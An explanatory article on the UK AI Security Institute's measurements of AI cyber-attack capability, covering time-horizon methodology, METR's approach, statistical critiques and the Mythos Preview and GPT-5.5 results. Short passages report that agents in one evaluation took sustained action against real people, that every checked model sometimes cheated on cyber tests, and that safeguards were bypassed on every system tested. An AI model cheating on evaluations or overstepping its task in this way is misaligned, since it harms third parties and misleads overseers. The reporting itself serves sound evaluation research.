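# The UK AI Security Institute's finding that AI cyber capability is growing faster than it had estimated

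## What the institute measures and why

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government body that tests advanced AI models. Among other things, it measures the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete without human help. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length models could manage was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and by May two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had performed well above even that faster trend. All three findings appear in AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* At that point the institute could not tell whether the two models' results were a one-off jump or the start of a steeper trend.

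### The institute and its access to models

The government founded the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The science and technology department, which then ran it, announced its present name in February 2025 (DSIT, 2025). The prime minister has since moved it to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). As of mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. Besides hacking, its research covers, among other things, what models can do in chemistry and biology and whether they could escape human control.

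Companies often let AISI test a model before its public release. This practice goes back to an agreement at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and by May 2024 AISI had tested one unreleased model. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, counted more than 30 advanced models tested and listed agreements with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. As AISI's director, Beaumont has no power to compel any of them. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations" in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, so a company can decline or delay testing. The trend AISI reports therefore covers the models that developers chose to share early, plus those AISI could test after release.

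AISI's early access can include more than one version of a model. In spring 2026 it received a second checkpoint (a saved version) of Mythos Preview, which did better on its cyber tests than the version it had tested a few weeks before. For some tests it also gets models without the safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring) meant to keep a released model from helping with attacks. These tests show what a model can do, though an ordinary user of the released product would often get a refusal. That difference is smaller than it sounds, because users can sometimes get around the safeguards. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, that it had found a way to do so for every system it had tested, though some took its experts far longer than others.

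techUK (2024), a trade association for technology companies, told its members that AISI did not intend its evaluations to certify models as "safe" or "unsafe", and that the institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. Because of that secrecy, outsiders cannot rerun the hacking tasks to check the finding.

AISI measures how fast AI capability is growing, as well as what the best current model can do, because one aim in the government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, was that the country should not be "caught off guard" by progress at the frontier. Knowing only what current models can do is of little help with that aim when countermeasures take longer to arrive than the next model. For example, Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* described the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as upcoming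 in April 2026. In October, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers were still considering what to add to it. Over those six months, a quantity that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 2.4-fold.

In an open letter in April 2026, the cabinet minister Liz Kendall cited AISI's figures for the growth rate, rounded to a doubling every four months, and urged business leaders to plan for rapid increases in capability over the next year. AISI also passes its results to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on defending their systems. Beaumont describes exercises in which officials rehearsed for capabilities that models did not yet have.

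### Models, agents and tokens

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. The ones AISI tests are mostly large language models, which take in and produce text. They process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the number of tokens a model uses roughly measures how much work it has done. A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem step by step in writing before it answers. Reasoning models emerged in late 2024, and AISI's 4.7-month estimate covers the period since then.

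A language model on its own can only produce text. To attack a computer, it needs a scaffold, which is software that runs the commands the model writes and returns the output as text. The model reads the output and writes its next command, and the loop repeats. A model that works in this loop and chooses its own steps towards a goal is called an AI agent. When AISI describes a result as autonomous or unaided, it means that no person suggested a next step or corrected a mistake.

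AISI limits the loop with a token budget, the most tokens a model may use on one attempt. For its trend, the budget is 2.5 million tokens per task, equivalent to nearly two million words of ordinary English. AISI calls this relatively low, and it has allowed up to 100 million on its longest tests. Results also depend on the scaffold. In one experiment for the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold around a single model. The model then needed only about 13% of the tokens it had used with a basic scaffold to reach the same 25% success rate. Because every result reflects the model, scaffold and budget together, AISI keeps the scaffold and budget modest and fixed so that it can compare models released years apart.

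Agents with real tools can also do things nobody asked for. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which agents with internet access took sustained action against real people. The institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened its controls.

### Narrow tasks and simulated networks

AISI runs two kinds of cyber test but bases its doubling estimates on only one, the narrow cyber suite. Each task in the suite is self-contained and tests a particular skill, such as exploiting flaws in websites or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without seeing its original code).

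Many of these tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, which human security enthusiasts have long used for practice and competition. The organiser hides a short piece of text, the "flag", where a solver can reach it only by finding and using a weakness. In an invented example, the solver receives a small program that asks for a password and prints the flag if the password is right. In an easy version, the programmer has left the password in the program file as readable text, and a solver who thinks to look there will find it in a minute or two. In a harder version, the programmer has scrambled the password, and the solver must study the program's instructions to work out the scrambling and undo it, which might take a practised person an afternoon.

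A computer can check whether the submitted text matches the flag, so AISI can run each task several times on each model and count successes without a human judge. But a matching flag does not prove that the model used the intended method. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The larger omission is the ability to combine skills over a long attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that even the institute's expert-level challenges test skills in isolation, while a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines and can take human experts days or weeks. Intruders have to decide which machine is worth attacking, remember what they found on earlier ones, and judge whether to persist when an approach fails. A task with one weakness and one flag requires little of that.

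For this reason AISI also builds cyber ranges, which it describes as simulated networks, built by experts, with vulnerabilities arranged into a chain of attack. The attack starts once the intruder has a foothold in the network. The best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network. It has 32 steps, from first exploration to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. A smaller range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

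Those two ranges test planning and persistence, but they are weakly defended. No security staff watch the network, and the ranges lack the defensive software that many companies run. A model is also not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm, whereas a human intruder who took the same actions in a well-run company might lose access within the hour.

AISI has since made its ranges harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls, whose designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. The range is still easier than many real targets in some respects. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber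 range* (2026) reports that automated protection ran on the machines but no security team responded to the intrusion, and that the network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud identity services that most organisations now rely on.

Both kinds of test measure a model working alone, so they do not show how much a skilled criminal could achieve with the model as an assistant. That could be considerably more than the model can do by itself.

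AISI bases its trend on the narrow suite because in May 2026 it had only two ranges, too few to fit a curve to. The suite has many tasks of widely varying length, and AISI had timed human experts on more than a third of them.

### Why the yardstick is expert time

A model's cyber time horizon is how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. AISI estimates that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, so its 80% horizon is 16 minutes. Its 50% horizon is longer, because a model that has to succeed only half the time can attempt harder tasks. The measure does not depend on how long the model itself takes.

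The doubling time is the number of months it takes for the horizon of the best models to double. AISI estimates it by taking the most capable model at each date and fitting a curve of steady doubling to their horizons. Starting from a horizon of 16 minutes, a doubling time of 8 months gives about 45 minutes after one year and a little over two hours after two. A doubling time of 4.7 months gives about an hour and a half after one year and about nine hours after two. AISI warns against using the curve as a forecast, so these figures only illustrate how much the horizon depends on the doubling time.

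AISI also publishes percentage scores, which are easier to produce. It sorts its tasks into four levels by the experience a person would need, from technical non-experts up to experts with ten years or more in the field. In late 2023 the best models passed fewer than 9% of the apprentice-level tasks, and two years later they passed about half. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. These percentages cannot show whether progress sped up between the first pair of figures and the second, because each depends on which tasks the testers included, and a score near 100% can barely rise, however much better the next model is.

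Expert time puts easy and hard tasks on one scale that non-specialists can understand. A manager who has never heard of reverse engineering can still grasp the difference between 15 minutes of a specialist's work and a full day of it. The scale has no upper limit in principle, so AISI can describe progress as doubling. In practice, the supply of long tasks limits what AISI can measure. The longest task in the narrow suite takes an expert 12 hours, and by May 2026 the newest models were passing nearly all of the long tasks, which testers call saturation.

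One objection to using human time to measure difficulty is that models struggle with some tasks people do quickly and easily complete others people find hard, as AISI acknowledges. For instance, a model can read a long program far faster than a human can, so a task that takes a person hours, mostly spent reading, may be easier for the model than that time suggests. AISI still uses human timings because it considers them more objective than the alternatives, and it limits each horizon to tasks similar to those in its suite. A 16-minute horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can do every task that takes a professional hacker 16 minutes.

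## How a cyber time horizon is calculated

AISI's method comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and worked out the task length at which each model would succeed half the time. They found that this length had doubled about every seven months for the best models released between 2019 and early 2025. AISI applies the method to hacking, using its own tasks and experts. Its May 2026 post focuses on the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time.

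Kwa and colleagues at METR combined two older ideas. In 2023 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, proposed rating an AI system by the most time human experts could be given and still do worse than the system on most tasks. The mathematics comes from item response theory, the statistics behind many school exams. It uses right and wrong answers to estimate each question's difficulty and each pupil's ability as numbers without units. Kwa and colleagues instead set each task's difficulty in advance, as the logarithm of the time people needed to complete it, so that they could express a model's ability in minutes.

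### Timing the experts

AISI timed people on about a third of its tasks. For the rest, it has only experts' estimates, which it acknowledges could be too high or too low. METR depends less on estimates. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that 29% of METR's tasks lacked a usable timing. At the other extreme, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to public collections of hacking tasks but relied heavily on AI help for the human times, and later listed this among the study's limits.

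METR has published more than AISI about how it timed people. It hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, gave them the same instructions and tools as the AI models, and recorded their screens to catch cheating. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts totalling 2,529 hours. They kept only the successful attempts and took the geometric mean of their times, so a task with one success in an hour and another in four hours counts as a two-hour task, whereas an ordinary average would give two and a half hours.

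Excluding failed attempts probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, since the people who finish them may be the quick ones. Kwa and colleagues recognised this but kept the rule, because many people had failed for reasons that would not apply to a model. Some got bored or lacked the right background, and the pay scheme gave people a reason to abandon a task for one they were more likely to finish.

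The resulting times are rough. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of estimates within a factor of four. A task that an expert estimates at two hours could therefore plausibly take half an hour or eight hours. If AISI's estimates are about as rough, no single rating in its suite is very reliable, and the accuracy of the horizon depends on errors averaging out over many tasks.

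### From test results to a horizon

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) describes how AISI ran 71 of its capture-the-flag tasks. Each model made five separate attempts at each task and received no partial credit.

This gives AISI a success rate for each task, which it can plot against the task's expert time. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, though unevenly, and AISI summarises the pattern with a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. One way to write it is

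P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b · log₂ t)))

where P is the chance of success and t is the expert time in minutes. The number a describes how well the model does on a one-minute task, because log₂ 1 is zero. The number b describes how quickly its chances fall each time the task length doubles.

The expression a − b · log₂ t is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. At a 50% success rate the odds are even and their logarithm is zero, so a = b · log₂ t. The 50% horizon is therefore 2^(a/b) minutes. At 80% the odds are four to one, so a − b · log₂ t equals ln 4, or about 1.39, and the 80% horizon is 2^((a − ln 4)/b) minutes.

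Take an invented model with a = 6 and b = 0.9. Its chances fall like this:

| Expert time | a − b · log₂ t | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 4.2 | 99% |
| 16 minutes | 2.4 | 92% |
| 64 minutes | 0.6 | 65% |
| 256 minutes | −1.2 | 23% |

Its 50% horizon is 2^(6/0.9), or about 102 minutes, and its 80% horizon is about 35 minutes. A second invented model with a = 12 and b = 1.8 has the same 50% horizon, but its steeper curve gives it an 80% horizon of about an hour. So two models with the same 50% horizon can differ a good deal in reliability on shorter tasks. In METR's 2025 results, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones.

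A computer searches for the values of a and b that make the observed successes and failures most probable. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports using a penalised fit, which means the computer also marks down extreme values. This can help when, for example, a model solves every task under an hour and fails every longer one. Without a penalty, the best-fitting curve drops vertically at one hour, with b infinitely large. Penalising large values of b keeps the slope finite.

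However, a penalty can flatten curves that should be steep. METR used one until March 2026, when it decided this was a mistake and made the penalty too weak to matter. The old penalty had generally lowered 80% horizons and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. This change cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI doesn't say how strong its own penalty is. If it has the same effect as METR's did, AISI's 80% horizons are somewhat too short.

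### The error bands

AISI draws a band around each horizon by repeating the calculation 1,000 times on resampled data. Each time, it picks tasks at random from the suite, returning each one to the pool before the next pick, until it has as many tasks as the suite contains. Some tasks are picked two or three times, and typically over a third aren't picked at all. AISI then resamples the model's attempts at each picked task in the same way, refits the curve and records the horizon. Statisticians call this a hierarchical bootstrap because it resamples at two levels, first tasks and then attempts. The outer band covers the middle 95% of the 1,000 horizons.

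The uncertainty interval around a time horizon can be very wide when the estimate depends on a few long tasks. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, with a 95% interval from under two hours to over twenty. In a METR (2026) piece on the method's limits, Kwa admitted to having no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

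Even these bands leave out errors in the human times, because every resample reuses the same times. *Against the METR graph*, an essay by Witkin in Transformer, criticises METR for this. METR acknowledges the gap and has tried to estimate its effect by adding extra noise to its task times, measuring how the horizons moved, and extrapolating back to times with no noise. On average, this lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, by 25% to 40%. METR thinks 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher, but it is very unsure of both corrections.

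### From horizons to a doubling time

The curve of steady doubling that AISI fits to the best models' horizons has the formula

h = h₀ · 2^(m/D)

After m months, the horizon is h₀ × 2^(m/D), where h₀ is the horizon at the start and D is the doubling time in months. On a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, this is a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the line climbs from 10 minutes to 80 over two years, the horizon has doubled three times and D is 8 months.

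If the time horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) in a year. That factor is about 2.8 for a doubling time of 8 months and about 5.9 for 4.7 months. AISI's revision between November 2025 and February 2026 therefore more than doubled the estimated yearly growth factor.

Some errors in the horizons cancel out when the doubling time is calculated. If every expert time in the suite were double its true value, every horizon would be doubled too, and the line would sit higher on the chart with the same slope. The choice of tasks also tends to shift all models' horizons in the same direction, because every model attempts the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust their doubling time more than any single model's horizon.

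### What a 16-minute horizon means

In AISI's example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes refers to how long the tasks take a human expert, not how long the model can work. The trade site Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore's Law* (2026) misread the measure as how long a model can "autonomously sustain" cyber operations. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects the same mistake and adds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

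METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its long tasks are ones like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

The 80% is the chance of success on a typical task of that length, and the chance on a particular task may be very different. METR found that GPT-5, which has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same tendency across METR's data. When a model attempted a task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same result 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts were independent.

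This matters for hacking because an attacker can often try again. If attempts were independent, a model with an 80% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in two tries 96% of the time. In practice, retrying helps less because many failures are on tasks the model can't do at all.

### Whether the experts were too slow

Witkin objects mainly to the people METR timed. METR recruited them largely through its staff's professional contacts and got about three successful timings per task. It paid them by the hour, which gave them a reason to work slowly. Witkin's best evidence comes from METR itself, which had asked contractors to fix problems in one of its code repositories. METR staff who maintained the code were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors. If a specialist needs one hour for a task that METR rates at five, a model that completes the task is much less impressive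 than its horizon suggests.

METR did not comment on the essay before publication, but it has answered most of these points elsewhere. It paid bonuses for success and for speed, though Witkin thinks people had too little chance of winning the speed bonus for it to change their behaviour, since it went only to the fastest person on each task. METR accepts that its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project, and recommends treating them as the times of a new hire or freelancer. On the repository problems, the models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would. Kwa also concedes that top engineers would be faster, but considers consistency more important, since a constant error does not change the doubling time.

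Witkin replies that the error probably isn't constant. Specialists might save hours on a long task but almost no time on a two-minute one. Correcting for that would narrow the range of task lengths and lengthen the doubling time. Kwa doesn't expect a large effect, because METR's tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, and even an error that grew with length would be small compared with that range.

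This defence is weaker for AISI. Its 4.7-month estimate covers only about 15 months of progress, or roughly three doublings. If AISI had overestimated the length of the longest tasks in that range by a factor of two relative to the shortest, the real growth would have been about two doublings, and the doubling time about seven months. An equal error in the other direction would reduce the doubling time to about three and a half months. A twofold error seems plausible, because METR found its own timings to be rough and AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has raised a similar worry about METR's estimate of how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of METR's longer tasks have no human timings.

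METR's time horizons may instead be too low, because people fail at long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's records to compare models' success rates with those of humans. It defines the horizon as the longest task length at which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. METR puts little weight on its human failure rates. Its usual method would give the people it timed a horizon of only about an hour and a half, although it was paying them for up to eight hours a task. METR attributes this low figure largely to the incentive to give up early. That seems right, and if so, the 1.9-month figure makes the models look better than they are.

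### Tidy tasks, and who chose them

METR's tasks have clear instructions and an automatic score. The environment mostly stays the same unless the model changes it, and a single mistake rarely makes the model fail the task. Witkin points out that on the messier half of METR's longer tasks, no model in the 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time, and argues that this should have been the main result.

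Kwa and colleagues measured how messy tasks were by scoring them on 16 features of real work, such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Each extra point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, after allowing for the task's length. But progress was about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates in both groups rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025.

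That is decent evidence that messiness lowers AI performance more than it slows improvement, at least when tasks are only mildly messy. No task in METR's set scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, whereas the researchers thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. An attack on a company with a security team watching would also be messy in METR's sense, and AISI does not claim its horizons apply to such attacks.

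The choice of tasks can also favour models that developers have trained on similar work. *How to game the METR plot* observes that METR had only 14 tasks of between one and four hours, and that most tasks of about that length are hacking contests or machine-learning exercises. Developers already train for both because customers want those skills. The essay doesn't accuse them of training to improve their METR results, but training for these skills could lengthen a model's horizon without making it better at much else. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) also notes that reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, works best on tasks that can be scored automatically. AISI's capture-the-flag tasks can be scored this way. Kwa accepts the problem and sees no easy way round it, because anything a computer can grade can also become training material.

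Another worry is that models have already seen the answers. METR recalculated its horizons without the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public, and most 50% horizons moved by no more than 5% to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell from about 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found that nearly all of the difference came from a few optimisation problems, which this model is unusually good at. So a few tasks can move a horizon by hours even if the model hasn't seen the answers. AISI gives a similar warning about its own suite, in which only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

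METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond METR's original tasks, which covered a limited range, and found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the lengths of the horizons differed widely. Horizons for visual computer use, for example, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Witkin, in a reply published at Transformer, objects that annotators guessed many of the human times in that comparison.

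Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, avoided some of the guessing by estimating each task's difficulty from which models had solved it. On METR's tasks, this difficulty score rose steadily with the logarithm of human time and accounted for 81% of its variation. Across several sets of tasks, they found a doubling time of about six months. They still needed METR's timings to convert their scores into minutes, so any flaw in those timings also affects their results in minutes. Their work is still good evidence that tasks which take people longer are generally harder for models too. However, Kwa cites a set of freelance programming jobs in which price, presumably a fair guide to the hours involved, didn't predict whether a model would succeed, and says the reason is still unclear.

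### Whether the curves fit

The logistic curve puts a strong model's chance of success on very short tasks at almost 100%, but real models occasionally fail trivial tasks. These few failures flatten the whole fitted curve. METR tested the effect by altering the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it passed every task under 15 minutes. Although the altered record was strictly better, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. METR also tried a range of other reasonable curves on the same model, and the highest and lowest estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon.

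Nguyen and Fithian found a different flaw when they fitted a more flexible curve to METR's 228 tasks. Tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted results more accurately on tasks left out of the fit.

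Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon falls in the middle of that flat stretch. Nobody has shown that AISI's hacking tasks have a similar flat stretch. If they do, some of the growth in AISI's horizons through that range took less improvement in the models than the chart implies. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential growth. They also plotted an ability score for each model that did not depend on converting difficulty into minutes, and after rescaling, the plot was almost identical to METR's original chart.

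The exponential trend is a separate choice. Kwa and colleagues also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, but both fitted much worse. They avoided more complex curves because, with only 12 frontier models, these would probably have fitted the noise. A curve that eventually levels off looks like an exponential early on, so the data could not show when growth might slow, if it does. Kwa thinks there is also a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, because an AI that could do everything a human expert can would have an infinite horizon. AISI calls its own exponential "an imperfect model".

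## The estimates of 2025 and 2026 and how firm they are

The evidence for AISI's 4.7-month doubling time is fairly good for such a short period. Progress after February 2026 is much harder to measure, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 passed nearly all of AISI's long tasks.

### Eight months, as an upper bound

The first estimate, from November 2025, appeared in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which AISI summarised in a post on 18 December. AISI charted the length of cyber task that the best models could complete in half of their attempts, which rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It estimated that this length doubled roughly every eight months, and described that figure as "an estimated upper bound".

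AISI gave its doubling time as an upper bound, meaning that it thought progress might be faster than its figure but was unlikely to be slower. An upper bound suits tests that tend to understate the abilities of the best models, as AISI acknowledged its own might. For example, its two-week scaffold experiment raised the model's success rate by nearly ten percentage points with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. If AISI understated the newest models' abilities by more than the older ones', its trend line was too shallow and its doubling time too long.

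The start and end points are vague but compatible with the estimate. Thirty months at one doubling every eight months is 3.75 doublings, or about 13-fold growth, which would take a horizon from 5 minutes to 67. Growth from exactly ten minutes to exactly one hour would have meant a doubling time of nearly a year, so the calculated doubling time depends a good deal on how far under ten minutes the earliest models' horizons were.

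In the executive summary, AISI wrote that task length was doubling roughly every eight months but left out that this was an upper bound, so someone who read only the summary would have taken it for a central estimate. AISI also wrote that "performance in some areas" was doubling at that rate, which is even looser, because a model whose time horizon doubles doesn't get twice the score on a test.

The percentage scores in the report also rose quickly, though models still struggled with multi-stage attacks. The names of AISI's difficulty levels are only rough guides. The 2025 report equated apprentice level with less than a year of experience, whereas AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) equates it with roughly one to three years.

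### The revision to 4.7 months

The February estimate was internal until AISI published it in May, though Liz Kendall's open letter had used a rounded version in April. AISI described 4.7 months as around half of the November figure, but it is nearer three-fifths.

The two estimates cover different periods, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily mean that the pace changed suddenly over the winter. The chart in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* went back to early 2023, while the February estimate starts in late 2024, when reasoning models emerged. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months from the end of 2024, it would have doubled about 1.3 times by mid-2025. That leaves about 2.5 of the 3.75 doublings implied by the eight-month figure for the previous two years, or one every ten months. The pace could therefore have changed once, in late 2024, and the eight-month figure would be an average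 of slow progress before that date and fast progress after it. This rough calculation assumes that AISI measured the same thing both times.

Late 2024 is a sensible place to begin a new trend, because the technology changed then. In the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI had already suggested that better reasoning and better scaffolds were probably reinforcing each other. But choosing a start date after seeing the results can make a trend look steeper than it is. AISI also acknowledges that it had only a small number of models to fit, and even fewer for its earlier estimates.

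Newer models presumably account for part of the revision. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the same month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. AISI later said that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex were the best at hacking of the models released that month, though they may have come out too late to be included in the February estimate.

The success rates also differed, at 50% for the chart in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* and 80% for the February figure. This difference can't explain the revision, because AISI says its November estimate was eight months at both rates.

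A change in the task lengths could matter more. AISI's 2025 chart relied on experts' estimates of how long each task would take, but by May 2026 AISI had timed people on more than a third of its tasks. If people took longer over the hard tasks than the experts had estimated, the timings would have raised the newer models' horizons more than the older ones' and so shortened the doubling time. If people were quicker than estimated, the timings would have lengthened it. AISI did not separate this effect from that of the new models.

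### What Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did

On 13 May 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had "significantly outperformed" the 4.7-month trend. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) covered the finding the next day. In July, AISI still estimated the doubling time at 4.7 months. Its list of posts shows no new doubling time from August 2026, the month to which some accounts date the finding.

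AISI had revised its number only once, although The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported two upward revisions in a few months. In May, AISI compared the new models with the existing trend but did not change the trend. The word "projections" in Help Net Security's headline is also misleading, because AISI had offered neither estimate as a forecast. Anyone who had used the eight-month figure to plan for 2026 would have been badly wrong within six months.

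The new models' results on long tasks were nearly perfect. By July the narrow suite had 96 tasks, six of which were eight hours or longer. AISI found that Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt with the usual cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and it completed the sixth on every attempt too when AISI lifted the cap.

*GPT-5.5 Ties Claude Mythos in Enterprise Cyber Attack Tests, AISI Finds*, from gentic news, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, slightly below the 73% that AISI had earlier reported for Mythos Preview. Both models failed about three in ten attempts at expert-level tasks but passed the longest tasks nearly every time, so longer tasks were evidently not always harder for these two models.

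### Why the horizon has no firm upper limit

The formula for the horizon divides by b, which measures how quickly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If a model does almost as well on 12-hour tasks as on one-hour tasks, b is close to zero, and a small change in b changes the horizon greatly.

Take three invented models that all succeed 90% of the time on one-hour tasks:

| b | Chance on a 12-hour task | 80% horizon |
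|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 3 hours |
| 0.2 | 81% | 17 hours |
| 0.1 | 86% | nearly 12 days |

The last two models differ by five percentage points on the longest tasks. Six tasks are too few to detect that difference, yet one model's time horizon is about 17 times the other's.

The same thing happens in bootstrap resamples that leave out most of the tasks the model failed. The curve fitted to the remaining tasks is almost flat, so the estimated horizon rises sharply and raises the top of the error band. AISI attributes the two models' large upper error bars to their near-perfect scores on long tasks, and says its tasks are too short to show how sharply the models' reliability would fall on longer ones. The Decoder describes AISI's chart as showing both models far above the two trend lines, with wide error bands on a vertical axis that runs from 6 minutes to four days. AISI found that without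 the token cap, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a horizon.

The lower end is also less certain than a perfect record makes it look. If AISI made five attempts at each long task, as it did when it tested open-weight models, Mythos Preview succeeded 30 times out of 30. If every attempt were independent, a model with an 80% chance of success on each would have about a 1 in 800 chance of doing that. But attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, AISI would in effect have six results, and the same model would have about a 1 in 4 chance of getting all six right. The real probability is somewhere between these two figures, probably nearer 1 in 4 if AISI's tasks are like METR's in this respect.

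Passing all six tasks doesn't put a model's 80% horizon above eight hours, because the curve also has to fit the shorter tasks that the model failed. In July, AISI estimated that the horizon at the current frontier was roughly two hours with the standard budget. That figure seems to come from a trend line through several models, so it may not be the best estimate for Mythos Preview. It still shows how far the calculated horizon can fall below the length of the longest task a model completes.

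The missing upper limit does little to weaken the claim that the two models beat the trend, since they need only be above the line, but it makes the size of the jump much less certain. AISI also points out that a different set of long tasks could give a different answer, because the six tasks may happen to be unusually easy or hard for AI models.

Successful cheating could also inflate the scores. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, every model it checked had sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber tests. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and knows of no published result inflated by cheating. It found no clear tendency for more capable models to try more often, so cheating alone probably wouldn't produce a rising trend, although more capable models may become harder to catch.

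### Leaving out one model at a time

With so few models, a single unusual one could skew the trend. To check, AISI refitted the trend up to February, leaving out one model at a time. The doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. That is growth of between 5.3-fold and 7.6-fold a year, compared with 5.9-fold with all the models included.

This is good evidence that the revision from eight months was not due to a single very strong recent model or a single very weak early one, because even the slowest refit gives a figure far from eight months.

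The real uncertainty must be wider than the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months, which is not an error band. Any two refits share nearly all their data, so they are bound to give similar answers. When statisticians use this procedure, called the jackknife, to estimate uncertainty, they scale up the spread to allow for the overlap. With eight models, for example, they would multiply the standard deviation of the refitted values by about 2.6.

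Removing one model at a time can also miss two models that distort the trend together. Suppose two strong models came out at about the same time, and both had trained heavily on capture-the-flag challenges. If AISI removed one, the other would still raise the trend line. This is plausible because a few companies make all the frontier models and often release several similar ones in a year.

Every refit uses the same tasks, expert times, token cap and start date, so an error in any of these affects them all. Comparing the refits would not reveal a twofold error in the relative task lengths, for example, even though such an error could stretch the doubling time to about seven months. AISI's uncertainty about how long experts take on the tasks therefore matters more to the 4.7-month figure than its choice of models does.

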